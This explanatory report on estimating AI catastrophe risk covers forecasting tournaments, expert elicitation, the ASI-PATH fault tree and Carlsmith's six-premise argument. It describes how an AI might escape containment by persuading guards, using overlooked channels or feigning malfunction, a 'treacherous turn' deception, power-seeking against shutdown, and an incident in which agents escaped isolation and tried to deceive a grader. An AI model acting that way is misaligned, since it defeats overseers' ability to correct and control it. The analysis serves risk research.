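By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

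| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but they were not, because the same general improvement in language models led to all four.

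Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the result supports using measured trends, such as METR's time horizon, where they exist.

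The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would follow.

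### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its questions are mostly about AI's abilities and its effects on work, science and the economy.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts. The definitions differ, so the dates are not directly comparable, but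 the two groups no longer seem far apart on timing.

Both may still underestimate how fast AI will progress. In 2025 only 23 per cent of the panel's experts predicted that AI would master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared that tier saturated. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

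The panel's work also shows that a forecast's meaning can easily change between the question and the report. The institute asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute at first reported as a 23 per cent chance of that scenario. These quantities are different, because someone could expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose the scenario and still be almost certain that it would not happen. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

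### How the answer scale changes the answer

A side study surveyed several hundred members of the public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI and 5 per cent for extinction from any cause, both between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. The institute then surveyed the same people again, but this time it showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in ...".

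| Extinction by 2100 | Answer in percentages | Answer as "1 in ..." | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

The experiment introduced the new format and the examples together, so it does not show how much each contributed. When the institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

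Asking for percentages can push answers too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1, and that averaging many forecasts does not always remove the error. But the lower answers are not credible either. Both groups in the tournament put the risk from natural events at 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000, which is the estimate with the most data behind it. A total risk of 1 in 15 million would be 600 times smaller than the risk from natural events, which is only part of the total.

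Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence.

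As of 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities and many of their members already had firm views, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but it could still matter. If a change of format reduced the experts' estimate of 3 per cent by a factor of only 100, it would fall well below the superforecasters' estimate. The tournament's briefing material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5 per cent, and this may have pulled answers towards that figure.

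### How to elicit a probability

Good practice starts with asking people only about things they are in a position to know. An AI researcher may know how quickly algorithms improve, but has no special knowledge of how armies and governments would respond to a hostile AI. The question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" combines both subjects with several others. An analyst can split it into parts and ask suitable specialists about each, much as Barrett and Baum recommend.

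For quantities and dates, analysts should ask experts for a distribution. An expert might give a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090, which is far more useful to a planner than "2045" alone. A yes-or-no event has only one probability, but it helps to ask why the expert chose it. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 10 per cent. One thinks every advanced AI would carry a 10 per cent risk. The other thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain theory is right, and that disaster is certain if it is right and impossible if it is wrong. Research that tested the theory would be far more useful on the second expert's view.

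The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for deciding how much weight each expert should get. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time and above the high value 5 per cent of the time. The analyst then calculates two scores:

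- Calibration measures how well these percentages match the results. With 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside an expert's range. If 12 do, the expert scores close to zero.
- Information measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ones.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight at all.

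Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions works when that skill carries over to the question of interest. The tournament gives no sign that it does for extinction, since accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to views on long-term risk. The result would also depend on which test questions were used. Using only those on AI progress would give the experts more weight and raise the estimate, while using all 38 would give experts and superforecasters about equal weight.

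### When an average hides a disagreement

On the resolved questions, the median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Pooling helps when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but it is less useful when two camps hold different theories. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups' figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Their ordinary average is about 10 per cent, while their geometric mean, which the 1975 reactor study used for its control rods, is about 1.5 per cent. The pooled figure therefore depends on the formula chosen, and neither group believes either result.

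An average also hides where people disagree, such as the particular steps on the way to a catastrophe over which Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel differ. Karger advises anyone who uses the tournament's results to run the calculation with each group's figures. If the decision is the same either way, the disagreement does not matter for that decision. For example, when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was eight times the other group's.

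### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Ordinary scoring methods cannot settle a forecast of extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 97 per cent and the superforecasters 99.62 per cent, so survival would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 1.03.

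*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes judging forecasters partly by how well they predict each other's forecasts. The tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for questions about distant dates. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested it on short-term questions whose outcomes could be checked. The study compared three groups of about 500 members of the public. The first tried to predict superforecasters' forecasts, the second was paid for accurately predicting the events themselves, and the third received no payment tied to accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

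Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard, but it works only if the group they are predicting is roughly right, because it cannot detect an error that everyone shares. In the tournament, participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak support for the superforecasters, because they got their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew. They were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say.

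Practice with rare events that have known rates, such as deaths from lightning, could teach people the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. That would reduce the distortion caused by the answer scale, but it would not show which of the two figures is closer to the risk from AI. Analysts can use Cooke's weighting on the intermediate steps that will resolve within a few years, such as whether AI models learn to evade shutdown. For the later steps, nobody can measure an expert's skill, so analysts can do little more than record each person's estimate and reasons separately for each step.

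## ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

An analyst needs a list of the steps towards a catastrophe before asking experts about each one. Barrett and Baum proposed such a list in ASI-PATH (the Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model), a fault tree they assembled from the published literature. It covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, and this "takeoff" continues until it is superintelligent. The AI then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

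### The top event and its six conditions

The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, that a superintelligence brings about. For this to happen, the AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage and must also act unsafely. Barrett and Baum divide each of these into three conditions. The AI gains the advantage if:

1. a takeoff to superintelligence is possible;
2. people create a seed AI;
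3. containment fails, meaning that no measure stops the AI from gaining the advantage.

It acts unsafely if:

4. human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
5. it does not make its own goals safe;
6. nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

AND gates join all six conditions, so in this model reliably preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Writers on AI disagree about most of these conditions. Some doubt that people could ever build an AI as intelligent as themselves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost any simple goal could be unsafe, since an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to improve its game. Bostrom thinks nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage.

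Barrett and Baum also assume that it is not in itself a catastrophe if humanity loses control over its own future, though they call this position contestable. In their tree, a superintelligence could rule the world without the top event occurring, as long as it ruled safely.

### The containment branch

The fault tree has two layers of defence below "containment fails". Takeoff limits are meant to stop an AI from improving itself to the point of superintelligence. If they fail, other measures may still stop the superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage, for example by keeping it disconnected from the outside world.

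Takeoff limits can fail in a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or in a soft takeoff, which gives them time to try. In either case, the AI might obtain more hardware, develop faster hardware or write better software, which makes six routes. Once the AI is superintelligent, its developers may not try to contain it, perhaps because they think containment would be useless or want the AI to have the advantage. If they do try, the AI may persuade a guard to release it, escape through a channel the designers overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that staff switch the containment off.

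The probability that containment fails depends heavily on whether an AND or an OR gate joins the two layers. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail "or" the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they write that the AI gains the advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains it. Only "and" fits their definition of containment, because a superintelligence that remains contained has no advantage over anybody. If each layer failed half the time, independently of the other, containment would fail 25 per cent of the time under AND and 75 per cent under OR.

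### Decision nodes

An ordinary fault tree contains only events and conditions. ASI-PATH also has decision nodes, which represent choices that people can make, with arrows to the events that those choices would make more or less likely. Barrett and Baum include five interventions:

- review boards, which would assess AI projects and steer or stop the dangerous ones;
- encouragement of safety research;
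- enhancement of human abilities, for example through brain-computer interfaces, so that people could keep up with an AI during a soft takeoff;
- confinement, meaning restrictions within the AI's own hardware or software that limit its effect on the world;
- enforcement, in which some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive advantage.

A separate arrow runs from the review boards to each way of creating a seed AI, because a board would not affect them all equally. A board might work well against "neuromorphic" AI, which partly copies the human brain and could require a large dedicated project, but do little about an intelligence that emerged from an existing network such as the internet. Another arrow runs to the event in which developers build a superintelligence without containment, since a board could insist on containment. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that a board could misjudge a project,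 miss a secret one, or have no authority abroad.

An analyst could compare such measures by adding probabilities to the tree. Suppose AI of a new design has a 0.4 chance of producing a seed AI, brain emulation has a 0.1 chance, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.46. A board that halved the chance from new designs would reduce the combined chance to 0.28, while a board that stopped brain emulation altogether would reduce it only to 0.40.

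### Why Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities

The branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe shows how many numbers the model would need. It covers three kinds of attempt: a mathematical proof before launch that the goals will stay safe, training that guides the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and anything else. Each kind can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the developers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff.

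That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events, and an arrow runs from the encouragement of safety research to each one. A numerical version of this branch alone would need 30 probabilities and 30 estimates of how much each would change with more research. Barrett and Baum saw no clear consensus on what it takes to make a superintelligence's goals safe, so they had little basis for such numbers. They treated every event as either true or false and called the result version 1.0.

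### Catch-all nodes

Barrett and Baum represented what they did not know in two ways. One was to add catch-all nodes, such as "other seed AI" alongside the known types of seed AI. They added similar nodes for other designs, other attempts at safety and other kinds of failure.

A catch-all node reminds readers that the list may be incomplete, but an analyst who wants a number still has to give the node a probability. If the known types of seed AI have a combined probability of 0.4, giving the unknown types 0.1 makes the total 0.46, while giving them 0.5 makes it 0.70. The total therefore depends largely on the analyst's general attitude to the unknown.

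Unknown possibilities can also lower the risk. If one successful approach is enough to make an AI's goals safe, an approach nobody has thought of yet is an extra chance of success.

### The "AND/OR?" gates

The other device is a gate marked "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where they do not know how two failures combine. One such gate joins the failure of safety measures that designers build into a seed AI with the failure of those that people take during takeoff. An AND gate would be right if an AI with safe goals at launch needed no further correction, since both sets of measures would then have to fail before the goals became unsafe. Either failure would be enough, making an OR gate right, if training during takeoff worked only on an AI that designers had already made open to correction, and if the built-in measures were not enough without that training.

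Suppose that the two measures fail independently, each with probability 0.3. With an AND gate, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With an OR gate, it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.51. If both gates are equally likely to be the right reading, the average is 0.30. The choice of gate changes the result nearly sixfold, with the same failure rates.

The difference grows with the number of measures. A second "AND/OR?" gate joins four features of the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and any other built-in measure. If each fails independently with probability 0.3, the combined failure probability is about 0.008 under AND and 0.76 under OR, which is more than 90 times as high. A common cause of failure would shrink the difference. If the measures always failed together, AND and OR would both give 0.3.

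The gate also affects which precaution is better. In the table, a funder can either make one of two measures perfect or halve the failure rate of both.

| Gate | No improvement | One measure made perfect | Both failure rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |
| OR | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

It is better to perfect one measure if the gate is AND, and to improve both if it is OR. In their companion chapter on risk management, Barrett and Baum recommend valuing research into such a question by the expected value of perfect information, which is the gain from knowing the answer before making the decision. A funder who knew the gate would face an average risk of 0.14, compared with 0.15 for one who had to guess. Uncertainty about the gate has a large effect on the estimated risk but hardly affects this decision, because both options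 are fairly good under either gate.

### Putting numbers on Bostrom and Goertzel

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put probabilities into the top layers of the tree. They used the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of Goertzel, who had published detailed criticisms of Bostrom's arguments. Three of the disagreements between Bostrom and Goertzel correspond to conditions in ASI-PATH.

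On containment, Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a moderately intelligent AI realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if they knew its real values, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel doubts that such an AI could keep up the deception, because lies soon become complicated to maintain and people would still be more intelligent than the AI. He expects it to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

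On human attempts to make an AI's goals safe, Bostrom argues that it is easier to build an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel draws on Sotala's argument that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but that AI is getting better at learning complicated things.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether an AI would correct its own goals. Bostrom expects it to protect the goals it has, because it is less likely to achieve them if it later wants something else. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He concedes that these values may be abstract enough to allow much that people would find abhorrent.

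The probability of catastrophe, P, is the product of the probabilities of the six conditions:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

Baum and colleagues set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1 because the two experts' disagreement was not about those probabilities. For the other three, they chose values to represent each expert's position and weighted each position by how convincing they themselves found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
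|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P₄: people fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P₅: the AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For containment, the weighted average is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.51. The other averages are 0.55 and 0.905, and the product of all three is about 0.25.

| Weights | Probability of catastrophe |
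|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues' own weights | 0.25 |
| Equal weights | 0.26 |
| Bostrom only | 0.51 |
| Goertzel only | 0.10 |

The tree shows where the fivefold difference between the experts comes from. Bostrom's figure is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for human attempts to make the goals safe, and 1.9 times for the AI's own correction of its goals. These ratios multiply to about 5.1. Given these values, evidence about how easily people can give an AI safe goals would narrow the gap between the two estimates the most.

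### How far to trust the 25 per cent

Baum and colleagues say that they chose the values with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that many could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They inferred the experts' positions from published arguments rather than asking them for probabilities. They add that both experts might be wrong, in which case the answer could be almost anything between 0 and 1. The close match between 0.25 and 0.26 is also partly a coincidence, because giving Goertzel's view of P₅ a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.1 would have made the result 0.15.

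Baum and colleagues gave three conditions a probability of 1, so their risk estimate assumes that a takeoff is possible, that somebody builds a seed AI and that nothing deters the resulting superintelligence. Yet they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were 0.2, the overall risk would fall from 25 to 5 per cent.

Multiplying the conditions together also treats them as independent, but a hard takeoff would make an AI harder to contain and leave less time to correct its goals. Suppose that hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and that containment and goal safety each fail with probability 0.9 in a hard takeoff and 0.3 in a soft one. Each then fails with an average probability of 0.6, and multiplying these averages gives a 0.36 probability that both fail. The correct probability is 0.45, the average of 0.81 for a hard takeoff and 0.09 for a soft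 one.

Changing the definition of catastrophe has an even larger effect. If loss of control itself counts as a catastrophe, the three conditions about unsafe action are unnecessary. With the other assumptions unchanged, only P₃ remains, and the weighted estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.51. The experts' figures become 0.6 and 0.5, so most of their disagreement disappears.

### Whether to confine the AI

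Baum and colleagues applied the tree to the decision of how strictly to confine an AI. Bostrom has favoured strict confinement, proposing a single international project whose scientists would live in isolation and communicate with the outside world only through one carefully checked channel. Goertzel argued for an open project because he thinks an AI is less likely to go wrong if it interacts with many people as it develops.

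In the tree, strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, which lowers P₃. But it may also limit the AI's contact with people, from whom it could learn human values, and this raises P₄. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect, so their analysis does not show whether strict confinement lowers the overall risk. They suggested that developers might reduce the conflict by giving a confined AI a large dataset of human decisions and ethical reflection.

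Even so, their illustrative values help to explain why the experts disagree about confinement. On Bostrom's values, the probability that people fail to make the goals safe (P₄) is already 0.9, so confinement can raise it only slightly. Even if P₄ rose to 1, confinement would reduce the risk if it lowered P₃ from 0.6 to below 0.54. On Goertzel's values, P₄ is only 0.4. If it rose to 1, confinement would have to lower P₃ from 0.5 to below 0.2 to reduce the risk.

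### ASI-PATH in 2026

The brain-emulation branch now looks much less important than it did in 2017. It requires developers to scan a whole human brain, convert the scan to digital form and run it as a simulation, whereas the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models that learn from enormous amounts of data. Brain emulation may still be possible, but current progress towards more capable AI does not depend on it. Human enhancement also looks less important as a safeguard, since Barrett and Baum had already warned that the necessary technology might arrive after the first seed AI.

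The branch for AI of a new design has held up better. It includes a "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is weaker than people at most things but unusually good at programming and AI research. Today's coding agents partly fit this description, and Anthropic reports that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, but their abilities are much broader than the description suggests. Review boards may be more practical than Barrett and Baum could have known, because leading models require large, expensive projects, which they thought boards could influence most.

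Their division between "before takeoff" and "during takeoff" is harder to apply. It suggests one seed AI and one moment of launch, whereas people and AI systems now build each new model together. Developers also shape their models' behaviour mainly through training with feedback, which is closer to the gradual guidance Goertzel favours than to a mathematical proof before launch.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far from superintelligent, but they escaped their isolation much as the containment branch describes. However, hundreds of them acted together, while the scenario in ASI-PATH centres on one AI improving itself.

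The incident is also some evidence about the treacherous turn. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from being able to deceive people with a web of lies. The agents' attempts to deceive the grader weaken that reasoning, but investigators detected the attempts, which is closer to Goertzel's stumble. Reversing the weight would raise the overall estimate only from 0.25 to 0.29, because Baum and colleagues assumed that this disagreement had little effect on containment.

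### Routes outside the tree

ASI-PATH leaves out several routes to catastrophe, such as people building a superintelligence directly, without a self-improving seed AI. Barrett and Baum's companion chapter includes this route in its simpler fault tree.

Another is a gradual loss of control with no single takeover. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes a possible route in which people hand over more and more of the economy and its infrastructure to many connected AI systems because these are productive. Eventually people can no longer manage without the systems, which can now run on their own. The systems keep pursuing their economic goals and leave people without the resources to survive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also counts passively giving up control as loss of control, alongside cases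 where an AI actively undermines human control.

People could also lose control of particular critical systems in which they deliberately installed AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes.

The catch-all nodes do not cover these cases because they sit below the six conditions, all of which the top event requires. If a catastrophe involves no seed AI, the second condition is false and the catastrophe's probability in the tree is zero. The simplest repair is an OR gate at the top, with ASI-PATH and the missing routes as inputs. If ASI-PATH has a probability of 0.25 and gradual loss of control has an independent probability of 0.10, the total is 1 − (0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.33.

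A separate branch would still describe a gradual process only crudely. Each company that automates its work may push its competitors to do the same, and a fault tree has no natural way to show such a feedback loop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for risks that involve feedback loops or cascading effects. This method examines how the people and machines that control a system interact, including cases where no single part has failed.

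### Whether an incomplete tree is useful

A fault tree with missing routes understates the risk, as the reactor study did when it neglected fire. A tree can also overstate the risk by omitting a safeguard. If the omitted safeguard works half the time, independently of the others, the true risk is half the estimate. The 25 per cent is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum.

Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic way to search for missing routes. Assessors first list an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect. They then look for dangers in each item and in the interactions between items, instead of starting from well-known scenarios. This should reveal some omissions, but the lists could also be incomplete.

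Supporters reply that an incomplete fault tree can still be useful. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, argues that even simple models can distinguish the factors that affect the outcome. ASI-PATH partly supports this view. It shows that Bostrom and Goertzel differ most about whether people can give an AI safe goals, and that confinement could help in one part of the tree but do harm in another. Neither finding requires a reliable estimate of the total risk.

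But missing routes can also distort a comparison between interventions. Suppose that confinement halves the 0.25 probability from ASI-PATH but does not affect gradual loss of control. If the gradual route has a probability of 0.10, the total risk falls from about 33 to 21 per cent, a reduction of about a third. At 0.50, the total falls only from about 63 to 56 per cent, and a policy aimed at gradual loss of control might do much more good. Analysts can use the tree to estimate how confinement affects the risk of takeover by a self-improving AI, but not to decide whether confinement should come before precautions against the other routes.

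Baum used a looser model in 2024. He listed abilities an AI might need to take over, such as planning, manipulating people, hacking and improving its own intelligence, and compared them with what language models could then do. He judged that planning was a major weakness of those models and that they had a low chance of being able to take over. Those findings are already out of date, since METR has measured models completing far longer tasks. Analysts can repeat the comparison whenever a new model appears, but they have no similar way to check the 0.6 and 0.5 for the containment of a superintelligence.

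## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and two later simulations

Baum and colleagues' estimate of 25 per cent is conditional on somebody building a seed AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of every step, including whether anyone would build dangerous systems, and put the risk at about 5 per cent by 2070. Others have since run Monte Carlo simulations of similar models, but the spread of results depends heavily on which uncertainties the analyst treats as correlated.

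### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, was worried about AI that seeks power. Like Omohundro's chess-playing AI, such a system would gather resources because they help with almost any goal, and would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

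Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. A system could meet these conditions without being superintelligent. The argument also doesn't require a seed AI, a sudden takeoff or a single dominant system, because many systems could each take some power until people had none left. It therefore covers some of the routes that ASI-PATH omits.

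| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
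| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimated each probability on the condition that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps influence each other. Unlike Baum and colleagues, he did not need to assume independence, but he had to imagine the situation at each step accurately.

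Carlsmith gave the second premise only 80 per cent because collections of specialised programs might do the work without any of them planning ahead. He thought the third less likely than not, partly because 50 years is a long time to work on the problem. In estimating the fifth, he allowed for people noticing and correcting early failures. On the sixth, he doubted that greater intelligence would by itself give an AI good values, so he expected little good from a future that AI had taken over. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, did not count a loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

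In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. He does not appear to have published new figures for the separate premises, but small changes to them would have been enough to produce the increase. Raising each of the first five by a seventh, for example from 40 to about 46 per cent, almost doubles the product. Treating the first two premises as certain also almost doubles it, since the other four multiply to 9.9 per cent. Developers already sell agents that plan and act for hours, so the second premise looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 2021.

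### From 0.00002 to 77 per cent

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and twelve allowed their estimates to be made public. The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad and the highest, over 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of Thorstad and two other reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

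| Premise | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
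| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 44% |
| Reviewer's overall estimate | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 65% |

Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's probabilities never differ by more than a factor of five on any premise, but the products of those probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100 because Kokotajlo is more pessimistic at every step. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers could simply select for AI that does not seek power. Kokotajlo expected the first systems of the kind Carlsmith describes around 2030 and thought society would respond badly to warnings.

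Half of the twelve reviewers put the risk at 2 per cent or less, and the median is about 3 per cent. The mean is about 17 per cent, and Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for most of it. As in the adversarial collaboration, the pooled figure depends on the formula used to combine the estimates.

### Does a chain of steps understate the risk?

Soares and Kokotajlo objected to the method as well as the numbers. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each step added to an argument tends to lower the final probability. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent gets 26 per cent from six steps and 7 per cent from twelve. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

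The bias can instead raise the estimated risk. Suppose the same cautious person lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80 per cent chance. Survival then has a probability of 26 per cent, and catastrophe 74 per cent. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many separate successes. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, likewise wanted the report to ask how humanity could reach lasting safety, not only how it might avoid each disaster.

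The later steps are also hard to imagine properly. To judge the fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world where AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power. In that world, the usual precautions have failed and people have probably ignored earlier warnings, so further failure is more likely than it seems today. A forecaster who overlooks this will set the probability too low. But damage on that scale might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the probability. Soares doubts that such a warning would come in time, because an AI able to do so much damage would have to be only slightly too weak to take over.

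The third problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith notes that a developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity, or that a less capable kind of system might seek power. He therefore accepts that his figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. If these other routes had a combined probability of 3 per cent, the total would rise from about 5 to 8 per cent. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 percentage points above the product of his six answers, which suggests he did not think the chain covered all of the danger.

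Carlsmith replies that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. To check his estimate, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to make all his answers consistent. He also had reason to suspect that his estimate was too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI.

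Carlsmith's checks guard against an estimate that depends on how the question is worded, but they can't show that an answer is right when all the versions agree on it. They also depend on one careful person comparing his own answers, and they could not be applied to the respondents in the first of the two simulations.

### *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent if artificial general intelligence is built, and said that an estimate of, for example, 3 per cent would make it change direction. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who writes as Froolow, argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

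Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions resembled Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that the AI would be built and dropped his 2070 deadline. An extra step excluded cases in which people deliberately told the AI to cause a catastrophe.

The simulation used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. About 51 per cent of the products were below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent were 50 per cent or higher.

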